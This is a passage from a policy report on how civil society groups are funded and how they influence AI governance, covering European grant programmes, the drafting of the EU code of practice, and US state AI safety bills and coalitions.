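According to the interviews, foundations usually entered the field because one person inside, such as a trustee or programme manager, saw how AI affected the foundation's existing work. A disability group might therefore do better to approach a programme manager at a disability funder than to make a general appeal about AI. According to the same review, foundations' interest could stall, as it had in the United States after surges around 2017 and in 2020. All three foundations on which grantees depended were still members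 of the European AI & Society Fund in March 2026, but the fund's strategy for 2026–2030, *Reclaiming AI for people, society and planet*, refers to cutbacks elsewhere in philanthropy.

### Core and project funding

Core funding pays for running an organisation, including salaries, rent and accounting, and leaves most spending decisions to its leaders. Project funding pays for agreed activities with their own budget and end date. Grantees' first priority in the 2023 survey was multi-year core funding. Some groups without it had to offer staff short, insecure contracts.

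The European AI & Society Fund provides core support through its Build grants. It renewed 14 of them for two years, as reported in its *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI*. The average grant is about €129,000, or €64,000 a year, probably enough to pay one experienced employee. Civio, a Spanish investigative group, received €77,000, while the Irish Council for Civil Liberties received €200,000 for its enforcement unit.

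Several grantees have described what this money made possible. Algorithm Audit, a small Dutch organisation, hired full-time staff and later led work on a Dutch technical agreement. The European Disability Forum used to depend on digital rights groups for guidance about AI but now has a full-time AI policy officer, according to the European AI & Society Fund. Civio won a case on algorithmic transparency in Spain's Supreme Court. The fund published these accounts, and grantees had reason to speak well of their funder, but a new post or a court judgment is easy to check.

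Core grants can still have conditions. Only eight of the 14 Build grantees were eligible for unrestricted money, which they can spend on any part of their mission. The fund also published a work plan for each grant. Homo Digitalis in Greece, for instance, will create a public register of AI systems that the authorities use. A founder should ask whether a "core" grant can pay for rent or a lawyer.

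The conditions for project money are tighter. The European AI & Society Fund's *Building Narrative Power* offers up to €150,000 to groups that develop and test public messages about data centres, jobs or young people. Work can start in February 2027 and must end by September 2028. Applicants should not rely on a renewal, and normally cannot ask for more than their previous year's budget.

The fund usually pays in three stages. A group with a €150,000 grant would receive €75,000 when it signed and €60,000 about halfway through, once it had spent the first payment. The last €15,000 would arrive only after the work was complete, so the group would need savings or another grant to cover its final bills.

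Competition for new grants is severe. The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) reports that the fund received 325 proposals for the 15 grants (4.6%) in its 2025 round on holding companies and governments accountable for AI harms. Existing grantees had much better odds, and 14 of the 24 that sought Build renewals got them. For its new communications programme, the fund planned to invite about 25 groups to submit full proposals and choose at most 15, with decisions due on 14 December 2026.

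Current grantees can also get small sums for needs that project budgets rarely cover. In 2025 the fund offered €10,000 for joint responses to new problems, which helped several groups respond to facial recognition and other biometric surveillance at Hungary's Pride marches. It also offered €5,000 for training and staff wellbeing, and 29 grantees asked for it.

Some of the most flexible money comes from a donor tied to an AI company. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced in October that 163 American non-profits would receive unrestricted grants totalling $50 million, an average of about $307,000 each. The recipients work in community services, the arts and local journalism, and they don't have to use OpenAI's products. The round was more than six times the size of Humanity AI's first. But many public-interest bodies would hesitate to apply, because they campaign for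 stricter control of companies like OpenAI.

### How the grants compare

The table compares typical grants for the three kinds of organisation. Grant-making practice varies too much for a reliable average, and the regional evidence is especially limited.

| Kind of body | Grant | Size | Length | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-interest, core | European fund's Build renewal | About €129,000 on average | Two years | Existing grantees only; some of the money is unrestricted |
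| Public-interest, project | European fund's *Building Narrative Power* | Up to €150,000 | Up to 20 months | Set themes; payment in stages |
| Public-interest, project | Humanity AI's open call | $75,000 to $1 million | Up to three years | US charity in the lead; community-led work |
| Regional | Luminate's grant for AISA | $110,000 | One year | A named project, through the DotAsia Foundation |
| Regional or catastrophic-risk | Astralis Foundation's call | Mostly $100,000 to $2 million | Varies | A plan for countries outside the US and China to make AI safer |
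| Catastrophic-risk | Coefficient Giving | Median $257,000 | Varies | A fit with the foundation's programmes |

Public-interest grants in Europe are smaller than those available to catastrophic-risk groups. To match Coefficient Giving's median grant, an organisation might need two European grants and have to write two sets of reports. The gap is narrower in the United States, where Humanity AI's first grants were $500,000 each. However, a public-interest organisation that loses a funder has many more foundations to turn to than a catastrophic-risk group does.

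EDRi, which is both a regional and a public-interest organisation, has a two-year Build grant of €120,000. It can apply to the European fund because it works in the region the fund serves. AISA cannot apply to that fund, and Humanity AI's call supported only projects based in the United States.

A regional body in Asia, Africa or Latin America will usually have to approach the members of these pools individually, as AISA has already done successfully with Luminate. Ford is another possibility, since it has regional offices across Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. Astralis Foundation is open to work on countries in several regions, but it says its call is meant to widen the role of democratic countries. That would be delicate for an organisation that also has to work with one-party states such as Vietnam and Laos.

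### What these foundations fund, and catastrophic risk

Both pools favour work on harms that people can already see. The European fund's grantees challenge police surveillance, speak for disabled people when officials write technical standards, and investigate the algorithms that governments use to decide who gets benefits. Foxglove plans to support more than 900 Amazon workers in a legal case about union-busting. Humanity AI's first grantees include groups working on civil liberties, journalism and the use of AI in poorly funded colleges. The European fund may add programmes on climate, labour and "social fabric".

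These funders offer very little to a donor who thinks AI could escape human control. Humanity AI lists security as a priority, but MacArthur's examples were driverless cars and automated loan decisions, and the open call left security out. Ford alone has an endowment of $16 billion. It is reasonable to complain that such wealthy foundations leave funding for work on the worst possible outcome to a few specialist donors, especially when one of those donors, Coefficient Giving, provides more than half of the money.

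The European AI & Society Fund argued in its 2023 review that Silicon Valley money, through effective altruism, had helped make existential risk prominent in public debate. The Future of Life Institute had just published a letter calling for a pause in AI development. The fund feared that officials would take the letter as the view of civil society, although Elon Musk's foundation largely paid for the institute and most of the signatories already had influence. In a 2026 essay, the fund added that Anthropic had "supercharged its valuation" while warning that its Mythos model could upend nations' economies and security. It argued that such stories give companies the money and power to decide how AI develops.

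This is a good argument against letting AI companies define the problem, but it does not show that the danger is small, because a warning can be both profitable and correct. A better defence of the foundations is that catastrophic-risk groups have their own specialist funders, who would give little to the European Disability Forum or a Greek group that investigates border surveillance. The European fund also chose data centres, jobs and young people as themes because opinion research suggested that the public cared most about them. This is a sensible method for a funder that wants to strengthen the public's voice, but a poor one for finding dangers the public has not yet noticed.

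The two agendas overlap more than this dispute suggests. Groups that defend the EU AI Act against deregulation are also defending its rules for the most capable models. MacArthur's aligned grants include $1 million to New America, a Washington think tank, for an international dialogue on shared AI challenges and related work on geopolitics. A catastrophic-risk group could plausibly propose a similar project.

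Differences over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would be harder to resolve. Humanity AI gave these models priority in its open call because it wants communities to control the technology they use. Many people who worry about catastrophe would restrict releasing the most powerful models this way, because a developer cannot recall them if they turn out to be dangerous.

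## Informing officials through research, consultation and private meetings

Organisations advise officials by writing briefing papers, answering consultations, training government staff, placing fellows in public offices, joining groups that draft rules and holding closed meetings. Briefing papers take little work, but officials can easily ignore them. Joining a drafting group gives an organisation access to the text of the rules, but it can occupy an employee for most of a year.

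### Briefing papers and technical skills

A briefing paper sets out a problem, the evidence and a recommendation in a few pages. Anyone can write one, so it suits a new organisation with no contacts. Research is the main expense. The European AI & Society Fund's *Strengthening technical expertise in civil society in Europe* (2025) gives a budget of up to €13,500 for about 20 days' work on one study, or €675 a day.

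Papers often fail because officials have already made the decision, or because the subject seems remote from their work. Singapore's digital minister described the second problem at the India AI Impact Summit. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, Teo (2026) advised starting ASEAN discussions with "near and present dangers", such as harmful AI-generated images and cyberattacks, and warned that other policymakers would lose interest if the conversation felt too theoretical. A group worried about loss of control could follow this advice without hiding its concerns by writing about, for example, groups of AI agents in government computer systems, a risk Teo also raised.

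Original evidence makes a paper harder to ignore, but many groups can't produce it. The €13,500 study led to the European AI & Society Fund's *Closing the expertise gap*, written with Civitates. It found that too few civil society organisations have the skills and capacity to examine digital products, although new EU laws rely on them to act as watchdogs. Those with the skills can get results. For example, regulators acted after civil society research into sexualised images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, and into gender bias in Facebook's job advertising.

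The report recommends long-term public money for technical work, including a share of the fees and fines that platforms pay under the EU's Digital Services Act. It also asks foundations to fund coalitions of technologists and campaigners, as some American funders do. The two funds have an interest in bringing more money into their field, but the shortage they describe is plausible, since few groups could hire both a policy officer and an engineer with one of the European fund's core grants.

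### Public consultations

In a public consultation, a government publishes a draft or a list of questions and invites replies by a deadline. Replying takes only staff time, and a small group in Athens has the same formal access as Google. The group also competes with many other respondents. The European Commission received more than 430 responses to its 2024 consultation on general-purpose AI.

Many consultation replies fail because they state principles when officials need specific wording. "The rules must protect fundamental rights" doesn't tell a drafter what to change. A more useful reply quotes a clause, explains how a company could comply with it and still cause harm, and suggests a replacement. This takes legal or technical knowledge, so the skills shortage affects consultations too.

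### Training and fellowships

Training gives an organisation days with officials who might otherwise meet it for half an hour. In Clingendael's course for ASEAN officials, participants worked in groups to identify the most pressing AI risks for their own institutions. An exercise like this also shows the trainers what worries officials at each institution. A course mainly requires teachers' time, plus travel if it is in person. The benefit can disappear quickly if the officials change jobs or are too junior to use what they learned.

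In a fellowship, an expert works in a ministry, regulator or legislator's office while an outside organisation pays some or all of the salary. In the United States, the Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Fellows are expensive, but they can explain a technical point on the day a colleague needs it. They must serve the office and cannot lobby for the sponsor. The office may lose a fellow's knowledge when the placement ends. Critics also object when a donor with a stake in policy pays for a government's advisers. This objection is stronger in a small ministry, where the fellow may be the only AI specialist.

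### Seats in standards groups

A seat in a drafting group lets an organisation comment on the same text several times. Two private European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the technical standards that will help companies comply with the EU AI Act. Few non-profits can spare a specialist for the whole process, which *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) expected to take up to three years.

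Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) puts civil society's share of the European committee on AI standards at 9%. The Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, points out that the EU has not used such standards to implement rules on fundamental rights before. The technical wording of a standard can hide a political choice, such as how much more often a recruitment system may wrongly reject women than men. A group that misses the meeting where this is decided may not learn about the decision until companies are already following it.

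The European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions, has been looking into how the Commission ensures transparency when it develops AI standards, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

### How the EU drafted its code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a good test of how much influence organisations gain by taking part in a consultation, because hundreds took part in this one. The AI Act sets broad duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, and the code explains how to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies. The Act allowed but did not require the Commission's AI Office to involve other interested groups (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025, *The European Union's AI code of practice*).

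The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text. Work began with an online meeting on 30 September 2024. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the drafting then followed a cycle:

1. The experts published a draft.
2. Participants discussed it in the working groups and had two weeks to comment in writing.
3. AI companies also met the experts in separate workshops.
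4. The experts revised the text.

The first three drafts came out in November, December and March. The experts missed the legal deadline of 2 May 2025, and the Commission published the final code on 10 July.

The Commission counted nearly 1,000 participants at the first meeting, including AI companies, businesses that use their models, civil society, copyright holders and academics. Marcelin and Apraxine cite a Commission figure of nearly 1,400 for the first round of drafting, while Corporate Europe Observatory counts nearly 400 approved organisations. The count of organisations is probably lower because some sent several people.

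### What civil society asked for and what it got

The main dispute was about which "systemic" risks the makers of the most advanced models would have to assess. According to Torchio and Goodger, the first draft had a single list of six risks. The second split the risks into two tiers. Companies had to assess the upper tier, which included nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, but the lower tier, which included risks to fundamental rights, was only "for consideration". The third draft weakened the lower tier further.

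In March 2025 a group of organisations and academics responded with an open letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). The signatories included the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute, and two think tanks that work on the safety of advanced AI, The Future Society and Pour Demain. The signatories wanted fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images on the main list.

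Part of their argument was that outside evaluators would examine only the risks a company had identified. A company that did not identify discrimination as a risk would not need to have its model tested for it or tell its business customers about the problem.

Supporters of the third draft argued that a systemic risk had to come from a model's most advanced capabilities, and that the firms building finished products could better deal with harms such as bias. The signatories replied that the Act covers both models and finished products, and that some of these harms come from how developers train a model. The reply is convincing for bias, because a firm that builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's model can test the tool but usually can't retrain the model.

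The table compares civil society's main requests with the final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces.

| Subject | Request | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights, child abuse material and intimate images | A place on the main list of systemic risks | Companies must consider them when they look for systemic risks |
| Outside evaluation | Required by default | Required for models with systemic risk, with exceptions such as models similar to one already shown to be safe |
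| Public information | Stronger duties to disclose | Summaries, where they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |

Torchio and Goodger welcome the end of the two tiers, but part of the distinction survived. Under the final code, companies must always assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also consider whether their models pose a systemic risk of discrimination, but may conclude that they do not. Catastrophic-risk groups therefore got a firmer commitment on their main concern than public-interest groups did.

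Torchio and Goodger also regret that the final version dropped protections for whistleblowers and lets companies wait until a model's release to give regulators a full report. They still call the code an acceptable compromise. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), by WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, is similarly mixed. WITNESS had asked for a broader definition of systemic risk and welcomed the one in the final code, but thought the Commission had put companies' interests ahead of civil society's requests on rights. *AI Act* (2025), by the trade association CCIA Europe, complains of a "disproportionate burden" on AI providers. Complaints from both sides do not prove that the code struck the right balance, since each had reason to keep pressing for changes before the next revision.

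### The complaint that companies had better access

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory with the German group LobbyControl, reports that roughly 30 companies, 15 of them American, could attend the workshops with the experts during the drafting. The other 350 or so organisations mostly took part in large online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and voted on them. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular questions. Participants could send emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments.

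These rules also made it hard to form alliances. The European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so its secretary general wrote down names from the screen and looked them up afterwards. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. At that point, according to ARTICLE 19's representative, officials said that only minor changes were possible.

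Many civil society groups relied on one or two people to follow the whole process, while a large AI company can assign a lawyer, an engineer and a lobbyist to a single draft. Employing one person full-time from the first meeting to publication would cost nearly €50,000 in salary, at the rate of an average European fund core grant.

Corporate Europe Observatory is a campaign group, and several of its interviewees were anonymous, but the European Commission's documents confirm the central fact. The Commission announced the company workshops in its original call for participants, on the grounds that the code was mainly addressed to these companies. That is a reasonable explanation, because drafters need to know whether a proposed test is technically possible, but it does not explain why civil society had to wait until March for a workshop. The Commission also promised to share minutes of the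 company workshops with all participants, but the investigation's sources said it had not.

The gap seems to have widened towards the end. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained in June that leading American companies had private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. After publication, a group of members of the European Parliament wrote that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while the Commission had not consulted Parliament on its significant changes (quoted by Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

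It is harder to show that access changed the text. Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. But the Commission also wanted companies to sign the code, and Euronews (2025) reports that the US government had sent the Commission a letter opposing it. The companies might have got this change without any workshops, because they could threaten not to sign, and Meta did refuse to.

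The two campaign groups also complained to the Ombudsman about the consultancies that supported the drafting (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). One consultancy, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award. Insiders told the investigators that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments, which could matter a good deal when hundreds of organisations are commenting. A professor of public management consulted for the investigation cautioned that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

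### AI Safety Connect's closed meetings

Convening a meeting gives an organisation more control over who takes part. The organisation chooses the guests and the subject, and can bring a minister and an AI company executive together. But meetings can be expensive for their length. AISA's 55-minute session in New Delhi had a minimum budget of $60,000, including follow-up work. A meeting can also look successful because important people attend, but fail because nobody agrees to do anything.

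AI Safety Connect, founded by Nicolas Miailhe, organises meetings every six months, at the international AI summits and during the UN General Assembly. In February 2026 it held a day of panels, demonstrations and a closed workshop in New Delhi, and a public panel three days later. According to Digital Watch, the public panel included OECD secretary-general Mathias Cormann, Singapore's and Malaysia's digital ministers, a World Bank vice-president and the AI safety donor Jaan Tallinn. Stuart Russell's International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and India's Digital Empowerment Foundation were co-hosts.

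The panellists disagreed about what to do first. Tallinn wanted to slow the race to superintelligence. Cormann put more emphasis on a shared system for reporting AI incidents, which could grow into an international response centre. The World Bank's Sangbu Kim wanted developing countries to build safety into their systems from the start, and suggested joint exercises with large technology companies to find weaknesses. Each proposal would need a different group of governments and companies, so a general call for "coordination" would do little to resolve the disagreement.

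The clearest direct result of the meeting was another meeting. The organisers also planned to publish findings from private discussions with senior industry figures. Singapore planned to update its list of safety research priorities, but that was already part of its own programme.

That meeting took place at UN headquarters in September. ChinaTechNews' *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), a reprint of a Manila Times report, describes it as an invitation-only event for about 300 heads of state, ministers, diplomats, executives and researchers. Yoshua Bengio spoke, as did officials from Finland, Canada and Kenya, a senior UN development official and representatives of Microsoft and Anthropic. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, argued that countries where people use AI should help set safety requirements, even if those countries do not develop it.

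Participants discussed why a company might delay reporting an incident. It may not yet know the cause of the fault, and reporting early could increase its legal liability. A "safe harbour" rule would reduce that risk and let other companies check for the same fault sooner. This subject suits a closed meeting, where companies can explain what would stop them from reporting and governments can ask what protection they would need.

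The meeting also drew attention to a call for mandatory testing, shared incident reporting and work towards international verification. Norway and Finland led the call, and 22 countries initially signed it. The report does not attribute the call to the meeting. AI Safety Connect may have helped to find more supporters, but the report does not show that it secured the 22 signatures.

### Civil society at the UN Global Dialogue

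The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN General Assembly had set it up for governments and other interested groups to talk. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), a UN News article, lists civil society among the participants, with governments, technology companies and academics.

The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network that works on internet rights, reports that its global programme director, Raman Jit Singh Chima, gave a keynote address during the high-level governmental segment (APC, 2026). The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Swiss non-profit, held a side event with Tsinghua University. APC members were also active at another UN forum in Geneva that week, so they could attend both events on one trip.

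Two coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, sent demands before the meeting. Their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) called for an approach to AI led by the Global South and based on human rights, development and environmental limits. Civil society's contribution is harder to find in some accounts of the discussion. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) attributes the main messages to governments, businesses and academia. That emphasis may reflect the news agency's priorities more than the UN's.

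A keynote speaker reaches many governments at once but has no control over what they do next. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, according to *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (Wang and Chen, 2026). A coalition that wants more than a speaking slot could use the months before then to find a government willing to put forward one of its proposals.

### Quiet access and public pressure

The best argument for private access to officials is that it allows early corrections. An adviser who sees a first draft may be able to fix a bad definition with one email. After publication, the same correction may mean reopening a compromise between several departments. Officials can also ask basic questions in private without embarrassment, which matters in countries with few AI specialists.

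An organisation that wants to be invited back to private meetings has a reason to soften its demands, and outsiders cannot see whether it has done so. The government can also cite the organisation's attendance as a sign of support. Reporters Without Borders left the EU code process, while other groups stayed because they feared a weaker text without them. One participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that by staying, "they get to rubber stamp it". Nobody can know what would have happened if more groups had left.

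The code's history suggests that organisations do better when they combine the two methods. Comments inside the working groups did not prevent the weak third draft. The signatories of the March letter then went public without giving up their seats, and the final code was clearer on the risks they had named. The letter may not have been the main reason, because legislators who had negotiated the AI Act were pressing the Commission on the same point. One of them, Brando Benifei, later said that the legislators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights.

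Companies also used both methods. Meta had access to the workshops and announced in February 2025, months before the final text, that it would not sign. Civil society groups could not make an equivalent threat, because the code could work without their signatures. They could only make the process look less legitimate by leaving, which works best when several well-known groups leave together and explain why.

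An organisation can protect itself by publishing its position before it enters a closed process and deciding which concessions would make it leave. Its members and funders can then see if it retreats from that position. A regional body that depends on a ministry's goodwill may still find a public letter too risky. It could instead publish its evidence without attacking the ministry, so that a national campaign group with less to lose could use that evidence.

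Rules won through private advice may also need a public defence. In autumn 2025, a few months after the code appeared, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. According to the European AI & Society Fund's *Standing up for safeguards*, the package reverses protections against high-risk uses of AI. Civil society groups responded with public campaigns and sought allies in the climate and labour movements, whose own protections faced cuts.

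## Changing laws through bills, coalitions and elections

A binding law needs legislators' votes, so civil society organisations write bills, join coalitions and, in the United States, spend money on elections. Their bills have led to AI safety laws in California and New York, both much weaker than earlier versions. In the 2026 elections, AI safety groups outspent the AI industry on congressional candidates, but their effect is hard to separate from that of a very good year for the Democrats.

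### How a group sponsors a bill

In California, a bill's "sponsor" is the outside organisation that proposes it, helps to write it and lobbies for it. The legislator who introduces the bill is its "author". (In New York and in Congress, "sponsor" means the legislator.)

The organisation first turns its aim into duties that a regulator could enforce. A draft bill has to specify which companies it covers, what they must do, whom they must inform and what happens if they fail. California's two main AI safety bills apply to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, a threshold that covers the largest developers but not a university laboratory.

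Next, the organisation needs a legislator to introduce the bill, ideally one who cares about the subject and gets on with the chair of the committee that will hear it. California limits how many bills each member may introduce and sets a deadline early in the year for introducing them. An organisation with a draft ready by the autumn can approach several offices before they have chosen their bills.

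The sponsor then recruits allies. Committee staff list a bill's supporters and opponents in the analysis that members read before they vote, and support from a union, a children's charity and a group of engineers is more persuasive than support from three AI policy groups. The sponsor also finds expert witnesses, drafts answers to objections and counts likely votes. Almost all of this is lobbying, so a charity has to stay within its lobbying limit.

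Opponents usually ask for amendments, and the bill's author decides which to accept. The sponsor can advise, or withdraw its support if the bill becomes too weak. Suppose a company objects to reporting every safety incident within three days, because it can't tell that quickly which faults are serious. The sponsor could support a longer deadline for most incidents in return for a one-day deadline when lives are in danger. This bargaining is much easier if the sponsor has already decided which clauses it could give up.

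### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth-led group Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security Action California, which campaigns on economic power. The bill would have made developers of the largest models take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

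Wiener made large concessions before the final votes. In August 2024, partly in response to Anthropic, he removed a proposed state agency and the threat of perjury charges, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google, Meta and former US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi still opposed it.

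The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He said it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. The sponsors had spent months bargaining with companies, but Newsom objected to the bill's basic design.

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Their final report, in June 2025, favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener had already introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, and expanded it along these lines. Encode and Economic Security Action California sponsored it with the Secure AI Project, which replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

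| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish one, with sensitive parts removed | Much the same, for large developers |
| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Every year, from 2026 | Dropped |
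| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and more for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

The ban on releasing dangerous models was the most important provision of SB 1047 that SB 53 dropped. If a developer's tests showed that a new model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, the developer could not have released it under SB 1047 without adequate safeguards. SB 53 instead requires the developer to follow its own published plan, so a company with a vague plan has more freedom than one with a strict plan. The fines are also smaller under SB 53. For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of up to $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

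SB 53 requires large developers to publish plans that they could previously keep private or abandon, and it lets the state fine them for breaking those plans. The stronger SB 1047 never took effect. The sponsors were probably right to accept a weaker law, especially as Newsom would have found it hard to reject a bill that followed his own advisers' recommendations.

### New York's RAISE Act

Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes took a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, through New York's legislature in June 2025. It barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

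Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. The agreed version follows SB 53 closely. It has no ban on release and caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It is stricter than California's law in some respects, setting a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creating an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

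In New York, a governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will change it the following year. A campaign that disbands after the legislature votes therefore misses some of the most important bargaining.

### Federal override of state laws

Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws on AI. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. Much of the industry wants a ceiling, arguing that fifty sets of rules would be costly to follow. Most safety groups would accept a ceiling only in exchange for strong federal rules, if at all.

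The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 for a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Children's safety groups and state officials from both parties objected, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so those laws stay in force unless a court blocks them or Congress acts.

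The main AI safety bill before Congress in October 2026 was the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in July. The Democrats won control of Congress in November (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Any bill the outgoing Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and its supporters will have to start again with new committee chairs. An organisation that wants to shape a federal standard should therefore take its draft to the incoming members now.

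### The leak of Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out its main provisions:

- **Blocking a model.** The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. No other agency could suspend a model.
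- **Outside evaluators.** They would register with the Commerce Department and report imminent risks within 72 hours. Developers could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result.
- **State laws.** The bill would override some state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It would leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act centre on disclosure and incident reporting, so the override could have removed most of what the groups behind those laws had won. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at Encode, called the draft infuriating. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that evaluators without licences would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks.

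Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writes that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Passing a weak law while Congress is ready to act could also delay a stronger one for years. The objection about delay applies to any compromise on AI safety, including SB 53, but it is stronger against a federal law that overrides state laws, because states could not then fill the gaps.

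Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his response at length. Cimino promised to make it clearer in the bill that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. Anthropic told lawmakers that the original wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

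On the other complaints, Cimino said only that Anthropic would continue the "dialogue" about blocking models and that it was probably time to re-evaluate the damage thresholds. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, considered even the promised change inadequate. He argued that the government should be able to take a model down first and defend the decision in court afterwards. Cimino was concerned that such a strong power needs protection against abuse. Mowshowitz accepts the risk of abuse but thinks it is smaller than the risk of an irreversible mistake.

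By 20 October, four days after the leak, the advocates had won a promise but not yet a new text. Their pressure worked partly because Anthropic presents itself as the company that takes safety most seriously, so it had more to lose from their criticism than a company that openly opposes regulation would have had.

The thresholds in the draft also show how concessions can spread. SB 1047 set its damage threshold at $500 million, but SB 53 raised it to $1 billion, and Cimino explained that Anthropic had copied its figures from California law. If a sponsor accepts a weak threshold to get a state bill signed, opponents in Washington may later describe it as the established standard.

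### Three coalitions of 2026

Coalitions let small organisations claim wider support than they could show alone. Three of those active in 2026 had very different aims.

| Coalition | Members | Demand | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for a moratorium | More than 60 civil society organisations and experts | A global moratorium on frontier AI | No global moratorium |
| MAP-AI letter | 80 organisations, academics, technologists and other experts | AI rules based on international human rights law | A common position; no known change in policy |
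| Pro-Human AI Coalition | More than 50 organisations on four continents | AI that is "safe, democratized, and fair" | A permanent organisation with five programmes |

The first has the simplest demand. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* presents it as a call to stop frontier AI worldwide. Governments can easily understand this demand, and anyone can check whether they have met it. But a moratorium would work only if the United States and China both joined, since nearly all frontier developers are based there, and each would want proof that the other had stopped.

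The second coalition, MAP-AI, published its letter on 2 October. It is a joint project of the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi and the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies as well as human rights groups. According to the Association for Progressive Communications' *MAP-AI Open Letter*, the coalition called on governments to write AI laws through open processes in which people outside technology companies play a large part. It also called on leading developers to follow existing UN and OECD standards on business and human rights.

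The MAP-AI signatories oppose a comprehensive treaty and a single global regulator. They want the UN to build agreement on a basic set of issues and use the next AI summit, in Geneva, to hold governments and companies to their commitments. They also want new warnings about AI to add to, not replace, concerns about discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of data workers.

Civil society groups want different things from governments, which would find it hard to follow both the MAP-AI letter and the call for a moratorium. A global halt would probably need a treaty and a central body to check compliance, and its supporters would want it quickly, but the MAP-AI signatories warn against letting urgency shut people out. Their approach suits harms that officials can study and correct over several years. If frontier AI could cause an irreversible disaster before they can do so, separate initiatives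 might be too slow.

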